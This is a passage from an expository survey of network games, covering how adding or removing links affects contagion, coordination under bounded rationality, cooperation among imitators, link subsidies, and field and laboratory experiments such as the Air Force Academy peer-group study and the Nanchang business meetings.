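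Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, explains such cases with cohesive groups. A group is p-cohesive if every member has at least a proportion p of its neighbours inside the group. An agent adopts the new action once at least a proportion q of its neighbours use it, and here q is 0.4. A group that uses the old action will never switch if every member has more than 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. Agents 3, 4 and 5 each have at least two thirds of their neighbours in their own group, which is more than 0.6. Adding the link 1–3 or removing the link 3–5 reduces agent 3's proportion to a half, which is below 0.6.

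Conversely, if a cascade stops short, the agents who have not switched must form such a group. A planner who wants an action to spread should therefore look for the cohesive groups that block it and change the links of their least attached members. To stop an action from spreading, the planner does the reverse. Without the link 3–5, the five agents form a path along which the new app spreads to everyone, and adding the link in time prevents this. Adding it once everyone has switched has no effect.

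Extra links to people who have not switched make switching harder, because an agent's decision depends on the proportion of its neighbours who have switched. Such links did no harm in the threshold games behind the k-core, where only the number of active neighbours mattered.

Morris studies how large q can be for an action to spread from a finite group to everyone in an infinite network. He calls this limit the contagion threshold and proves that it never exceeds ½.

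| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| A line | 1/2 |
| A square grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 |
| The same grid with diagonal links | 3/8 |
| A line of villages with nine residents each, all linked within a village and each linked to one resident of each adjacent village | 1/10 |
| A hierarchy in which everyone has nine subordinates | 1/10 |

Diagonal links help an action spread because they increase the share of adopting neighbours for agents at the edge of the area that has already adopted. Next to a straight edge, an agent on the plain grid has one adopting neighbour out of four, while an agent on the grid with diagonals has three out of eight. Adding these links everywhere therefore allows any action with q between ¼ and ⅜ to spread.

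The villages block contagion because they are cohesive. Contagion fails in the hierarchy because an action moving down reaches many people at each step, but they do not know each other and so cannot reinforce one another's choice. Morris shows that contagion is easiest when the number of people within reach grows slowly with each step and agents far from the starting group all have a similar proportion of their neighbours closer to that group.

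*Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) describes the same condition for finite networks. Several cohesive groups can each settle on their own action, so neighbours mostly agree while the population as a whole does not.

As long as every agent keeps getting chances to switch, the order in which they reconsider does not affect whether contagion succeeds, except at the exact threshold. The location of the first adopters does matter. Morris cites work by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that, on the plain grid, an action with any q below ½ will spread if a small random share of agents start with it. Scattering some early adopters may therefore achieve as much as adding links.

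### When the old equilibrium survives

A best-response cascade begins only if the link change gives some agent a reason to change its action. In *Changing the Game*, Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) assume more generally that agents stay at the old equilibrium if it is still an equilibrium after an intervention, even if a better one is available. They call this assumption status-quo inertia.

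In an example from Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues, two players each earn 3 if both keep an old standard and 5 if both adopt a new one. A player who adopts the new one alone earns 1, so keeping the old standard is an equilibrium. It remains one if adopters receive a subsidy of less than 2, so under inertia both players still keep the old standard. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues conclude that removing or replacing the old option is often more effective than paying people to abandon it.

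They do not discuss links, but their test also applies to changes in links. On the messaging network, adding the link 1–4 preserves the old equilibrium, but adding 1–3 destroys it. A planner who expects inertia must choose link changes that make the target an equilibrium and also give at least one agent a reason to leave the present outcome.

Sometimes no link change can guarantee that agents reach the chosen equilibrium. The three residents in the first section each report crimes only if two neighbours do, so nobody reporting is an equilibrium on every graph. But new links can make the effects of a temporary payment permanent. If the planner introduces the three to each other and pays two of them to report, the third joins in. Each then has two reporting neighbours, so all three continue when the payments stop. Without the introductions, the two paid residents would stop reporting when the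 payments ended.

Inertia is an assumption. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues illustrate it with cases from climate policy, finance and war, but say that these are not causal tests. People who experiment or make mistakes may leave an equilibrium even when they have no calculated reason to.

### Agents who make mistakes

Log-linear learning is a standard model of such mistakes. At each step, a randomly picked agent chooses an action, with each action's probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), where β measures the agent's rationality. The agent chooses uniformly at random when β is 0, and almost always chooses a best response when β is very large.

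Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, apply this rule to a task that agents either attempt (action 1) or don't (action 0). An agent who attempts it earns 1 − θ for each neighbour who does the same and loses θ for each who doesn't. An agent who doesn't attempt it earns nothing. The number θ is both the task's difficulty and the proportion of neighbours who must attempt it for an agent's own attempt to be worthwhile.

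This game has a potential function, a single number for each outcome that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever agent switches. Here it is the sum, over all links, of

- 1 − θ if both agents play 1,
- θ if both play 0,
- 0 if they differ.

An agent with two neighbours playing 1 and one playing 0 gains 2(1 − θ) − θ by switching from 0 to 1. The potential rises by the same amount, since two links now match and one no longer does.

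In the long run, the share of time the group spends at each outcome is proportional to e^(β × potential), so the outcome with the highest potential is the most common. In that outcome, everyone plays 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 if θ is above ½. Game theorists call this outcome risk-dominant, because its action is the better choice for an agent who thinks each neighbour is equally likely to play either action.

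Wang and colleagues prove that every added link raises the long-run probability of the risk-dominant outcome. When θ is below ½, that outcome is everyone playing 1. A new link adds 1 − θ to its potential, and no other outcome gains more. For three agents with β = 2 and θ = 0.3, adding the link that turns a path into a triangle raises the probability that all three play 1 from 49% to 74%.

The risk-dominant outcome can be the worse one. If θ is 0.7, everyone would earn more by attempting the task together than by leaving it alone. But at this value, closing the path raises the probability that nobody attempts the task from 49% to 74% and lowers the probability that everybody does from 10% to 7%. A planner who adds links to encourage a difficult joint project may therefore make it more likely to fail.

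More links can make up for agents being less rational. For networks where every agent has K neighbours, Wang and colleagues derive a level of rationality, β, that is enough to reach any desired probability and is proportional to 1/K. For 14 agents, θ = 0.3 and a probability of 90%, a β of 12.2 is enough when each agent has two neighbours, and 1.9 is enough when all agents are linked to each other.

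### Spreading links evenly

Wang and colleagues find that a planner with a fixed number of links should usually spread them evenly. Poorly connected agents gain little from matching their neighbours, so they make more mistakes. Suppose four agents have four links, with β = 2 and θ = 0.3. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, all four play 1 about 69% of the time. If three agents form a triangle and the fourth is linked to only one of them, this falls to 63%. In the linear-quadratic game with complements, by contrast, the best graphs concentrated links on a few agents.

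The case for regular graphs, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, is strongest when β is small. The probability then depends on the graph only through the number of links and the sum of the squares of the agents' numbers of neighbours, and spreading the links evenly minimises that sum. For moderate β, Wang and colleagues prove only that regular graphs maximise a lower bound on the probability. A regular graph also did better than the irregular graphs they generated with 14 agents and 42 links.

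They also state that regular graphs are best in very large networks for any β, provided no agent has too large a share of the links. The proof treats the potential of a randomly chosen outcome as normally distributed. This approximation is accurate for typical outcomes but not for the extreme ones, which matter most when β is large. On a ring of 100 agents with β = 2 and θ = 0.3, the approximation understates the sum that determines the probability by a factor of about 10,000. The result may still be true, but this proof does not establish it.

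A planner may also be able to vary the strength of links. In *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization* (Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos, 2025), the planner chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for every pair, with a penalty on the total weight. The problem is convex, so any average of best solutions is also a best solution. Since the agents are identical, relabelling them turns one best solution into another, and averaging over all relabellings gives a best solution with the same weight on every pair. This weight falls as agents become more rational. If some pairs cannot be linked, the best weights are generally unequal, and finding them is slow because the calculation covers every combination of actions.

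### Long-run probabilities and waiting times

These results describe the long run, which may be too far away to matter. For example, if 20 agents on a ring all play 0, with θ = 0.3 and β = 2, an agent who reconsiders plays 1 by mistake with probability 23%. Each agent next to it then has one of its two neighbours playing 1 and prefers to play 1 too, so one mistake can spread.

On the complete graph, a mistake lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3 for each of its 19 neighbours and has a probability of about 1 in 90,000. No agent prefers to switch to 1 until six agents are playing 1 at the same time. The complete graph makes it almost certain that everyone plays 1 in the long run, but a group that starts at 0 would in practice never get there. A planner who expects agents to start at the wrong outcome may do better with fewer links, and could add the rest after the group has switched to 1.

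Research that Morris reviews supports this. Glenn Ellison showed that agents on a line reach the risk-dominant outcome quickly, while convergence is very slow when everyone interacts with everyone else. Peyton Young found that convergence is also fast when every agent belongs to a small, close-knit group, even if the groups have no links between them. A few mistakes are enough to switch a small group to the new action, and the group's cohesion then keeps its members from switching back. When agents make no mistakes, the same cohesion blocks a cascade.

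### Agents who copy their neighbours

An agent who copies successful neighbours looks at what they earn in their own positions, which may be quite different from its own. It does not consider what it would earn itself by switching, so imitation can lead to outcomes that are not Nash equilibria.

On the star from the first section, the best equilibrium has only the centre investing, which earns the centre 1 and each leaf 2. If the centre imitates a leaf, it stops investing and everyone earns nothing. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because any agent could gain 1 by investing. But agents who only imitate stay there, since no investor is left to copy.

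In *Evolutionary network games*, Cimini (2017) finds the same result for large networks, using the mean-field approximation described earlier. When agents copy only neighbours who earn more, the best-shot game ends with no investors unless everyone invests at the start. If agents play best responses instead, they reach a Nash equilibrium. Imitation does lead to an equilibrium in a coordination game, where copying a neighbour is often the right choice. Which equilibrium agents reach depends on the payoffs and on how many agents start with each action. Graphs chosen to support a best-shot equilibrium are therefore of little use if the agents imitate each other.

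Imitation can also sustain cooperation that best responses would eliminate, as it sometimes did in Chen and Heydari's simulations. In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b, while a defector does neither. Cooperators next to other cooperators do well, and their neighbours may copy them.

Biologists usually study this with death-birth updating. At each step, a random agent gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour, with a slight preference for neighbours who earn more. Natural selection "favours" cooperation if a single cooperator at a random position is more likely to take over the population than a single defector. When payoffs have only a slight influence, a lone cooperator among 200 agents takes over about once in 200 attempts, so cooperation is favoured even if it takes over only slightly more often than that.

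The best-known rule is that, on large graphs where everyone has k neighbours, cooperation is favoured when b/c is greater than k. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) gives an exact threshold for any graph. It traces each agent's strategy back to the agent it was copied from, then to the agent that one had copied, and so on. This path is a random walk on the graph, and two agents are likely to share a strategy if their walks soon meet. Let tₙ be the expected time until two walks meet if they start n random steps apart.

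Consider a cooperator and a rival two steps away, who compete to be copied by an agent between them. The cooperator certainly pays c, while the rival is less likely to be a cooperator, by an amount proportional to t₂. The cooperator's neighbours are one step away from it and the rival's neighbours are three steps away, so the cooperator's advantage in benefits received is proportional to t₃ − t₁. Cooperation is favoured if b(t₃ − t₁) is greater than c × t₂, which gives a threshold of

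(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

when t₃ is larger than t₁. A computer can find the meeting times by solving a system of linear equations. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) applies the same approach to games that change over time.

If each of N agents has k neighbours, the threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which approaches k as N grows. In a small population, adding links raises the threshold much faster than under the simple rule.

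| Neighbours per agent, N = 20 | b/c needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 36 |
| 10 or more | No ratio is high enough |

When agents have many links, a cooperator benefits its rivals as often as its fellow cooperators. This makes cooperation harder to sustain among agents who imitate others, although the same links make noisy coordination more reliable.

### Joining two uncooperative groups

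A few well-placed links can have the opposite effect. In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) start with groups, such as cliques and stars, in which selection never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. They then calculate what happens when the planner connects two or more of these groups.

| Groups | Connection | b/c needed in large groups | With 100 agents per clique |
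|---|---|---|---|
| Two cliques of n agents | One direct link | n² | 10,000 |
| Two cliques | A chain through one broker | 0.4n² | 4,000 |
| Two cliques | A chain through two brokers | 4n | 400 |
| Ten cliques | A ring of cliques | 1.25n | 125 |
| Two equal stars | A link between the centres | 2.5 | – |
| Two equal stars | A chain through one broker | 3 | – |
| Ten equal stars | A ring of centres | 1.6 | – |

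For cliques, the link makes cooperation possible in principle, but it requires a benefit 10,000 times the cost, which is not realistic. Placing two brokers between the groups reduces the required benefit considerably, though it remains far above what most joint activities could offer. Arranging more than two cliques in a ring reduces it further.

The required benefit is much lower for stars, and it does not grow with the size of the group. With two stars of equal size, no benefit is large enough until a single link joins their centres, after which a benefit of 2.5 times the cost is enough. If one star has four times as many leaves as the other, the requirement rises only to about 3.1 times the cost.

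The position of the link matters here too. In the public goods game of the previous section, a link between two contributing centres was the most harmful one the planner could add. Among imitators in the donation game, a link between the centres makes cooperation viable. The graphs are alike but the payoffs and the adjustment rule differ, so a planner who knew only the graph could not tell whether to add the link.

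## What happens when agents choose their own links?

Link design assumes that the planner's graph stays in place. In practice, agents can drop a link that the planner added, form one that the planner never intended, or give some contacts more time than others. The planner can still decide who meets whom or pay agents to connect, but the agents determine the final graph.

### Paying for effort or paying for links

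Dasaratha and Shah let agents choose their links in the linear-quadratic game with complements. Each agent i chooses an effort aᵢ and, for every other agent j, an amount gᵢⱼ to invest in their link. The link's strength is Gᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢ, so either agent can strengthen it alone. The payoff is

Uᵢ = bᵢaᵢ − ½aᵢ² + Σⱼ (ρGᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + sᵢⱼGᵢⱼ − ½fᵢⱼgᵢⱼ²)

where bᵢ is the private incentive to make an effort, ρ measures how much linked agents' efforts reinforce each other, and fᵢⱼ measures how costly it is to invest in the link. The number sᵢⱼ is the link's own value, apart from its effect on effort. It is positive for two students who enjoy each other's company and negative for two who would rather avoid each other.

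The planner wants higher efforts and has a fixed budget. It can pay agent i an amount βᵢ for each unit of effort and σᵢⱼ for each unit of strength in the link with j. In equilibrium, an agent who invests in a link chooses

gᵢⱼ = (ρaᵢaⱼ + sᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼ) / fᵢⱼ.

Agents who work harder invest more in their links, and stronger links make them work harder still. Either subsidy raises both effort and link strength.

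The main theorem is that the best plan never subsidises a link whose own value is zero or positive. The best plan must subsidise a link if the link's own value is negative, both agents invest in it and the planner subsidises both agents' efforts. Both results assume that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the subsidies and that a larger budget would help the planner.

Suppose there are two agents with b = 0.7, ρ = 1 and f = 10, and the planner wants each to make an effort of 1. The table compares ways of achieving this.

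| Link's own value, s | Effort subsidy, β | Link subsidy, σ | Link strength | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.8 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| −0.8 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

When s is 0, subsidising effort alone is cheapest. When s is −0.8, the cheapest plan combines the two subsidies.

In this example, a link subsidy of σ can replace an effort subsidy of 0.2σ. At the target, the effort subsidy costs 0.2σ per agent. The link subsidy costs σ times the link's strength, or 0.2σ(1 + s + σ), which is 0.2σ(s + σ) more. If s is zero or positive, the link subsidy always costs more, because the planner also pays for the part of the link that the agents would have built for its own sake. If s is −0.8, the link subsidy costs less for any σ below 0.8, because the agents build only a weak link by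 themselves and paying for its strength is cheap. The saving is largest when σ is 0.4.

Neither the cost of building links, f, nor whose effort the planner values most affects whether the planner should subsidise links. In Dasaratha and Shah's simulations, even a planner who cared only about the total strength of links usually did better by spending some of the budget on effort. The no-subsidy result extends to any convex cost of effort, provided the cost of links rises steeply enough and spillovers do not grow too fast with effort.

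### When people form links for other reasons

The conclusion can reverse if agents ignore the game when choosing their links. For example, students may pick friends whose company they enjoy, while the planner cares about grades. In this version, agents first invest gᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼ)/fᵢⱼ in each link and then choose their efforts. Subsidising effort no longer strengthens any links, so the planner loses the indirect benefit that made effort subsidies attractive.

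For two identical agents, the first small payment is better spent on the link if ρa² is greater than s. With b, ρ and f as before, each agent makes an effort of 1 when s is 1.5, so effort subsidies are still better. Raising effort by 10% costs 0.15 through effort subsidies and 0.23 through link subsidies. But when s is 4, each agent makes an effort of 3.5, and a 10% rise costs 0.54 through effort subsidies and only 0.15 through link subsidies. The planner pays an effort subsidy on every unit of effort, so effort subsidies become expensive when agents already work hard, while the cost of a link subsidy depends only on the strength of the link.

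Dasaratha and Shah prove that the best plan subsidises links alone when the unsubsidised network is close to the point at which efforts would grow without limit. The theorem covers a narrow set of cases, because near that point even a modest budget could raise efforts without limit. A best plan therefore exists only if the budget shrinks towards zero as the network approaches that point. The example with s = 1.5 shows that effort subsidies can be better when feedback is weaker.

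A planner therefore has to know why people connect. If two firms collaborate because research is profitable, subsidising their research will also strengthen their collaboration. But if two students are friends because they play the same sport, paying them to study will not strengthen their friendship.

### Links that need two people's consent

Many links require both agents to agree. Nash equilibrium is then too weak a test, because neither agent can create a missing link alone, so even two people who would both gain from meeting could stay apart in equilibrium. Sadler and Golub (2021), in *Games on Endogenous Networks*, call an outcome pairwise stable if it passes three tests:

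- No agent gains by changing its action while the graph stays the same.
- No agent gains by dropping a link.
- No two unlinked agents would both gain by linking.

Agents take everyone's current actions as given when they consider a link. A stricter version also requires that no agent can gain by changing their action and dropping several links at the same time.

The stable graphs have a simple form if the value of a link depends only on the actions of the two agents it joins and no agent is indifferent about a link. The form depends on whether more active agents make better partners and whether being active makes an agent more or less willing to link.

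| | More active agents are better partners | More active agents are worse partners |
|---|---|---|
| Active agents want links more | Nested split graph, with the most active agents best connected | Overlapping cliques of agents with similar actions |
| Active agents want links less | Overlapping cliques of agents with similar actions | Nested split graph, with the least active agents best connected |

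Studying together can belong in the lower left cell. Hard workers are good study partners but have little time for friends. Suppose Ann studies least, Bob studies more and Carol studies most, and Ann and Carol are friends. Carol would also accept Bob, because he is a better partner than Ann. Bob has more time than Carol, so if she is willing to spend time with Ann, he is too. All three therefore end up linked. Competition for status belongs in the upper right cell. People with many friends gain more from showing off, but those who show off are less pleasant friends.

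These results limit which designs can last. In the study game, a star with three leaves cannot be stable, because at least two of the leaves would be on the same side of the centre when ranked by how much they study, and those two would become friends. A ring of four or more agents fits none of the cells. In the linear-quadratic game with a fixed cost per link, however, agents' own choices lead to nested split graphs. The planner's best graphs also belong to this family, but the agents may settle on a different graph within it.

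Sometimes no outcome is stable. Sadler and Golub give an example with two agents who each choose whether to work. Without a link, both work, and a link would be worth ¼ to each, so they form one. Once linked, both stop working. The link is now worth −¼ to each, so they drop it and start working again. In the first section, a planner could create an equilibrium by removing a link between two agents, but here the agents would restore the link.

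### Designed peer groups at the Air Force Academy

*From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) reports an attempt to improve students' grades by designing their peer groups. Each squadron at the US Air Force Academy includes about 30 first-year cadets, who live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and have little contact with other squadrons. The academy had long assigned cadets to squadrons at random, which let the researchers estimate how cadets affected each other's grades.

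They sorted cadets by predicted grades into weak, middle and strong thirds. In the classes of 2005 to 2010, weak cadets did better in squadrons where more of their peers had verbal test scores in the top quarter. A weak cadet's grade point average was about 0.05 higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such peers.

The experiment covered the 1,314 cadets who entered in 2007 and the 1,391 who entered in 2008. The academy randomly assigned half of each class to 20 control squadrons, formed in the usual way, and the other half to 20 squadrons that an algorithm formed to help weak cadets. The algorithm placed many weak cadets with many high verbal scorers, which left most of the middle cadets in squadrons of their own.

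| Cadets | Predicted effect on grades | Actual effect on grades |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | +0.053 | −0.061 (p = 0.055) |
| Middle | +0.016 | +0.082 (p = 0.041) |
| Strong | +0.003 | −0.012 (not significant) |

The weak cadets did worse by about as much as Carrell and colleagues had expected them to improve. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers simulated the experiment 1,000 times using their original estimates, the effect on weak cadets was negative in only 39 simulations. Cadets had not generally stopped influencing each other either, since peer effects in the control squadrons were similar to those in earlier years.

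The researchers later asked cadets to name up to five people they had studied with and five friends from their first year. The table shows, in percentage points, how weak cadets' answers differed between designed and control squadrons, and how they would have differed if cadets had chosen at random within their squadrons.

| Share who were | Study partners: actual | Study partners: random | Friends: actual | Friends: random |
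|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cadets | +17.1 | +12.5 | +20.1 | +13.5 |
| Middle cadets | −21.4 | −10.5 | −10.5 | −11.4 |
| Strong cadets | +4.2 | −2.0 | −9.5 | −2.2 |
| High verbal scorers | +6.4 | +10.3 | +0.4 | +11.2 |

The algorithm gave weak cadets many more peers with high verbal scores to choose from, but the share of their friends who had high scores hardly changed. Weak cadets chose each other more often than they would have by chance. Once the academy let them choose roommates, they also picked strong cadets less often than they would have by chance.

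This supports the researchers' view that new friendships within the squadrons undid the design, but does not prove it. Nearly three quarters of the rise in weak study partners came from the squadrons' composition, because the algorithm had also placed more weak cadets together. The survey recorded a small, statistically insignificant increase in weak cadets' likelihood of having strong study partners, although Sadler and Golub write that it fell. The largest change was the loss of middle study partners. Carrell and colleagues acknowledge that weak cadets may simply need middle cadets around them to benefit from strong ones. Only about a quarter of cadets gave usable answers, and they were recalling friendships from at least a year earlier.

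### Why the middle might matter

Sadler and Golub use their study game to show how a small change in a squadron could help weak cadets while a larger one harms them. In the version they apply to squadrons, each cadet's effort is the average of their own ability and the efforts of all their friends. Cadets refuse any friend who studies less than half as much as they do.

| Abilities in the squadron | Friendships | Effort of each weak cadet |
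|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 6, 9 | Everyone with everyone | 5.5 |
| 4, 4, 6, 9, 9 | Everyone with everyone | 6 |
| 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 | Two separate groups | 4 |

Replacing one middle cadet with a strong one helps the weak cadets, but replacing the second as well splits the squadron. Before anyone has friends, a strong cadet with ability 9 makes an effort of 9 and refuses a weak cadet who makes an effort of 4. If a weak cadet with ability 4 befriends a middle cadet with ability 6, the weak cadet's effort rises to 4.67. This is just over half of 9, so a strong cadet will now accept the friendship.

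The third squadron has another stable outcome in which everyone is friends. Each weak cadet then makes an effort of 6.5, the highest of all. The cadets do not reach this outcome if they start as strangers and add one friendship at a time, but if an organiser brought them all together first, nobody would want to leave. Sadler and Golub suggest that a more coordinated effort to encourage collaboration might have worked at the academy, but the experiment did not test this. They built the model after the results were known, so its fit with those results is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

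### Business meetings in Nanchang

In a second field experiment, the planner organised repeated meetings, and people formed useful links. For *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Cai and Szeidl (2018) worked with the government of Nanchang, a city in southeastern China, to invite young firms to join business associations. About 5,400 firms expressed interest. The researchers selected 2,820, randomly assigned 1,500 of them to groups of about ten, and told the other 1,320 that there was no room.

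The managers in each group met monthly for a year, starting in August 2013. At a typical meeting, they toured a member's firm and then spent hours discussing borrowing, suppliers, hiring and other business matters. Average attendance was 87%. Managers who came to at least ten of the twelve meetings and answered the surveys received a government certificate, which they valued at about 0.7% of a typical firm's annual profit. Control firms could earn the same certificate by answering the surveys.

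| Outcome, compared with control firms | During the year of meetings | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +8.1% | +10.3% |
| Annual profit (RMB) | +257,000 | +326,000 |
| Number of clients | +9% | +13% |
| Number of suppliers | +9% | +9% |
| Management score (standard deviations) | +0.21 | +0.22 |

The first-year rise in profit was about a quarter of the control firms' average profit. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 16% for the first-year effect on sales. Managers' reported sales matched the firms' accounts equally well in both groups, so managers were not just reporting better results to please the researchers. Cai and Szeidl estimate that the profit gain was about twice the cost of the meetings, including managers' time.

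To find out whether regular meetings themselves created partnerships, the researchers also invited 466 of the managers to a single meeting with a different group. These managers went on to do business with an average of 0.3 people from the one-time group. The number from their regular group was 1.2 higher during the programme and 1.3 higher in the following year. They also received referrals from 2.2 more people in the regular group during the programme, and said they would entrust more money to its members. A year of meetings was evidently much more effective than one introduction, but the effect of the number of meetings cannot be separated from that of the length of the acquaintance, because the one-time groups first met six months later.

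Managers also shared information, but less freely with competitors. The researchers told some managers about a government grant for firms. Managers who had not been told were more likely to apply if someone in their group had been. The difference was 41 percentage points in groups with few competitors, but only 20 points in groups with many. Competition did not affect how far news of a personal savings product spread. Linked agents may therefore help each other in some ways but not others.

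The effects may not hold for every firm. The managers had volunteered, and their firms had about twice as many employees as firms that did not respond. The generally positive results also did not extend to groups of small firms in the same sector.

### Predicting behaviour on an unobserved graph

Both planners controlled who could easily meet, but neither chose the links. Cadets could choose friends from a squadron of about 30, and many chose people like themselves. Managers spent a year in a group of ten, where a firm could gain by finding a supplier or client unlike itself. These differences may help explain the contrasting results, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so we cannot tell which difference mattered.

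For the academy's design, the researchers assumed that the peer effects found in randomly mixed squadrons would also hold in squadrons with few middle cadets. In the designed squadrons, high verbal scorers made up 38% of weak cadets' peers on average, compared with 28% in earlier years. The share had occasionally reached 50% before, but squadrons with the same share of high scorers could have very different mixes of other cadets, and so different friendships.

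Carrell and colleagues found no sign of this in earlier data. They looked at squadrons that happened to contain many weak and many strong cadets but few in the middle. By most of their measures, weak cadets in these squadrons did slightly better than average, although there were few such squadrons and none of the differences was significant. The researchers say they know of no method that would have reliably predicted the outcome.

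Cai and Szeidl measured the average effect of randomly composed groups of managers, whatever links formed inside them, so they did not need to predict which managers would work together. An organiser who ran similar meetings for similar firms could reasonably expect similar gains.

Using their results to design better groups would be riskier. They found that having peers with 10% more employees raised a firm's sales by about 1%. An organiser might therefore put small firms with very large ones, but this would repeat the academy's assumption that the same relationships will form in a new mix of members. The organiser also can't give every firm larger peers. If the effect is the same for all firms, moving a large firm from one group to another helps the second group only as much as it harms the first.

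The meetings also suggest that a planner may only need to support links for a limited time. In the year after the programme ended, 57% of managers still met at least one group member about once a month, without the certificate as an incentive. Managers may not have held meetings earlier because they did not know whom to invite, did not trust strangers or did not want to organise them. Dasaratha and Shah leave such obstacles out of their model, in which agents already know everyone they could link to. A temporary payment for meeting could therefore be worthwhile even when the resulting links have positive value and need no permanent subsidy.

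Weak and strong cadets at the academy already lived side by side, so introductions alone were unlikely to be enough. If they found each other's company unrewarding, the link's own value was negative, and in that case paying them to study together might help. The academy could try such payments in a few squadrons before redesigning all of them, and record who studies with whom as well as the grades.

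## Do link changes shift behaviour in laboratory experiments?

In the laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and the starting graph, record every choice and repeat the game with new groups. Several experiments on changing links use the donation game, in which a player who cooperates pays 5 cents per neighbour and each neighbour receives 10 cents. Players must make the same choice towards all their neighbours.

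As in Chen and Heydari's simulations, defecting is the best choice in any single round, so changing the links cannot make cooperation a one-round equilibrium. A planner has to rely instead on repetition, reciprocity and the choice of partners.

Suppose two linked players each cooperate until the other defects. While both cooperate, each earns 5 cents a round. A player who defects earns 10 cents once and nothing afterwards. If each round is followed by another with probability p, continued cooperation earns each player 5/(1 − p) cents on average, which is at least 10 cents when p is ½ or more. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium of the repeated game. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

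Punishing a defector is harder in a larger group with fixed links. A player who stops cooperating to punish a defector also hurts the neighbours who cooperated, and they may then stop too. Cutting a link hurts only the defector and saves a cooperator 5 cents a round.

### Experiments on fixed graphs

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether the arrangement of links matters when players cannot change them. They placed 24 people on one of five graphs, ranging from four separate cliques of six to a random graph, and gave everyone five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The program multiplied each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and the five neighbours, but the contributor's share was always less than the amount they gave.

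Contributions fell in much the same way on all five graphs. Across 23 games, no round showed a significant difference between graphs (the smallest P-value was 0.17). With only three to eight games per graph, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also did not test the effect of the number of links, since everyone had the same number.

In 30 further games, a computer played four of the positions, and each computer player contributed either everything or nothing throughout. Nearly every person had exactly one computer player as a neighbour. People gave more next to a full contributor and less next to a free rider, but the effect was no stronger in cliques than on the random graph. Links among a player's neighbours made their contributions more alike, which helped if the computer player contributed everything and hurt if it contributed nothing.

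Generosity also failed to spread. In a final set of 20 games, the generous computer players sat in adjacent pairs. People two steps away from them gave slightly less than people in the same positions in games without computer players. People with two generous neighbours gave less than people with one, perhaps because free riding had become more tempting. A planner cannot expect one well-placed cooperator to start a cascade like those in coordination games.

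The number of neighbours seems to matter. Rand, Nowak and colleagues varied the average number of neighbours, k, and the ratio of the benefit of cooperating to its cost, b/c, in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*. Cooperation stayed high on fixed graphs when b/c was greater than k. It decayed when b/c was k or less, or when the researchers kept shuffling the players. This matches the evolutionary rule for large graphs. In the game with 5 and 10 cents, b/c is only 2, so players with four or five neighbours should gradually stop cooperating.

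Extra links can also make coordination harder. Gonzalez, Aggarwal and Morrison, in *A Cognitive Account of Density Effects in Highly-Interdependent Networks*, paid people more when their choice matched their partner's. People coordinated 72% of the time in separate pairs, 58% in a lattice and 52% when everyone was linked to everyone. Everyone choosing the same action is an equilibrium on all three graphs, so the links affected only how well people reached one. When one option paid well whatever the partner did, the coordination rate was about 95% on every graph.

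Gonzalez and colleagues think that people with several partners mix up what they have learned about each. In their computer model, agents that kept a separate memory of each partner coordinated about equally well on all three graphs. This suggests that a planner might reduce the problem by making partners easier to tell apart, but the model does not show that this would help people.

The position of particular people can matter too. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and another accepts or rejects the offer. The researchers first identified responders with a strong preference for fair offers. When these responders occupied the best-connected positions on an uneven graph, they influenced their neighbours' offers more, and the group became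 fairer.

### When players choose their partners

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) let players change their links between rounds. Nearly 800 volunteers took part in groups of 20 to 30 (Harvard Gazette, 2011). Cooperation stayed high only when players could change their links often. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that defectors became twice as eager to cooperate after the others excluded them.

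Changing links may also make players less sensitive to their current neighbours. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, suggest that a player surrounded by defectors may still cooperate to attract better partners. But selfishness remained contagious in their changing networks.

In these early experiments, players could change only randomly selected links. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players choose their own partners. A new link needed both players' consent, but either could cut an existing one. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, first with one set of payoffs and later with another.

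| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Original points per link | Modified points per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | −5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 7 | 7 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −1 |

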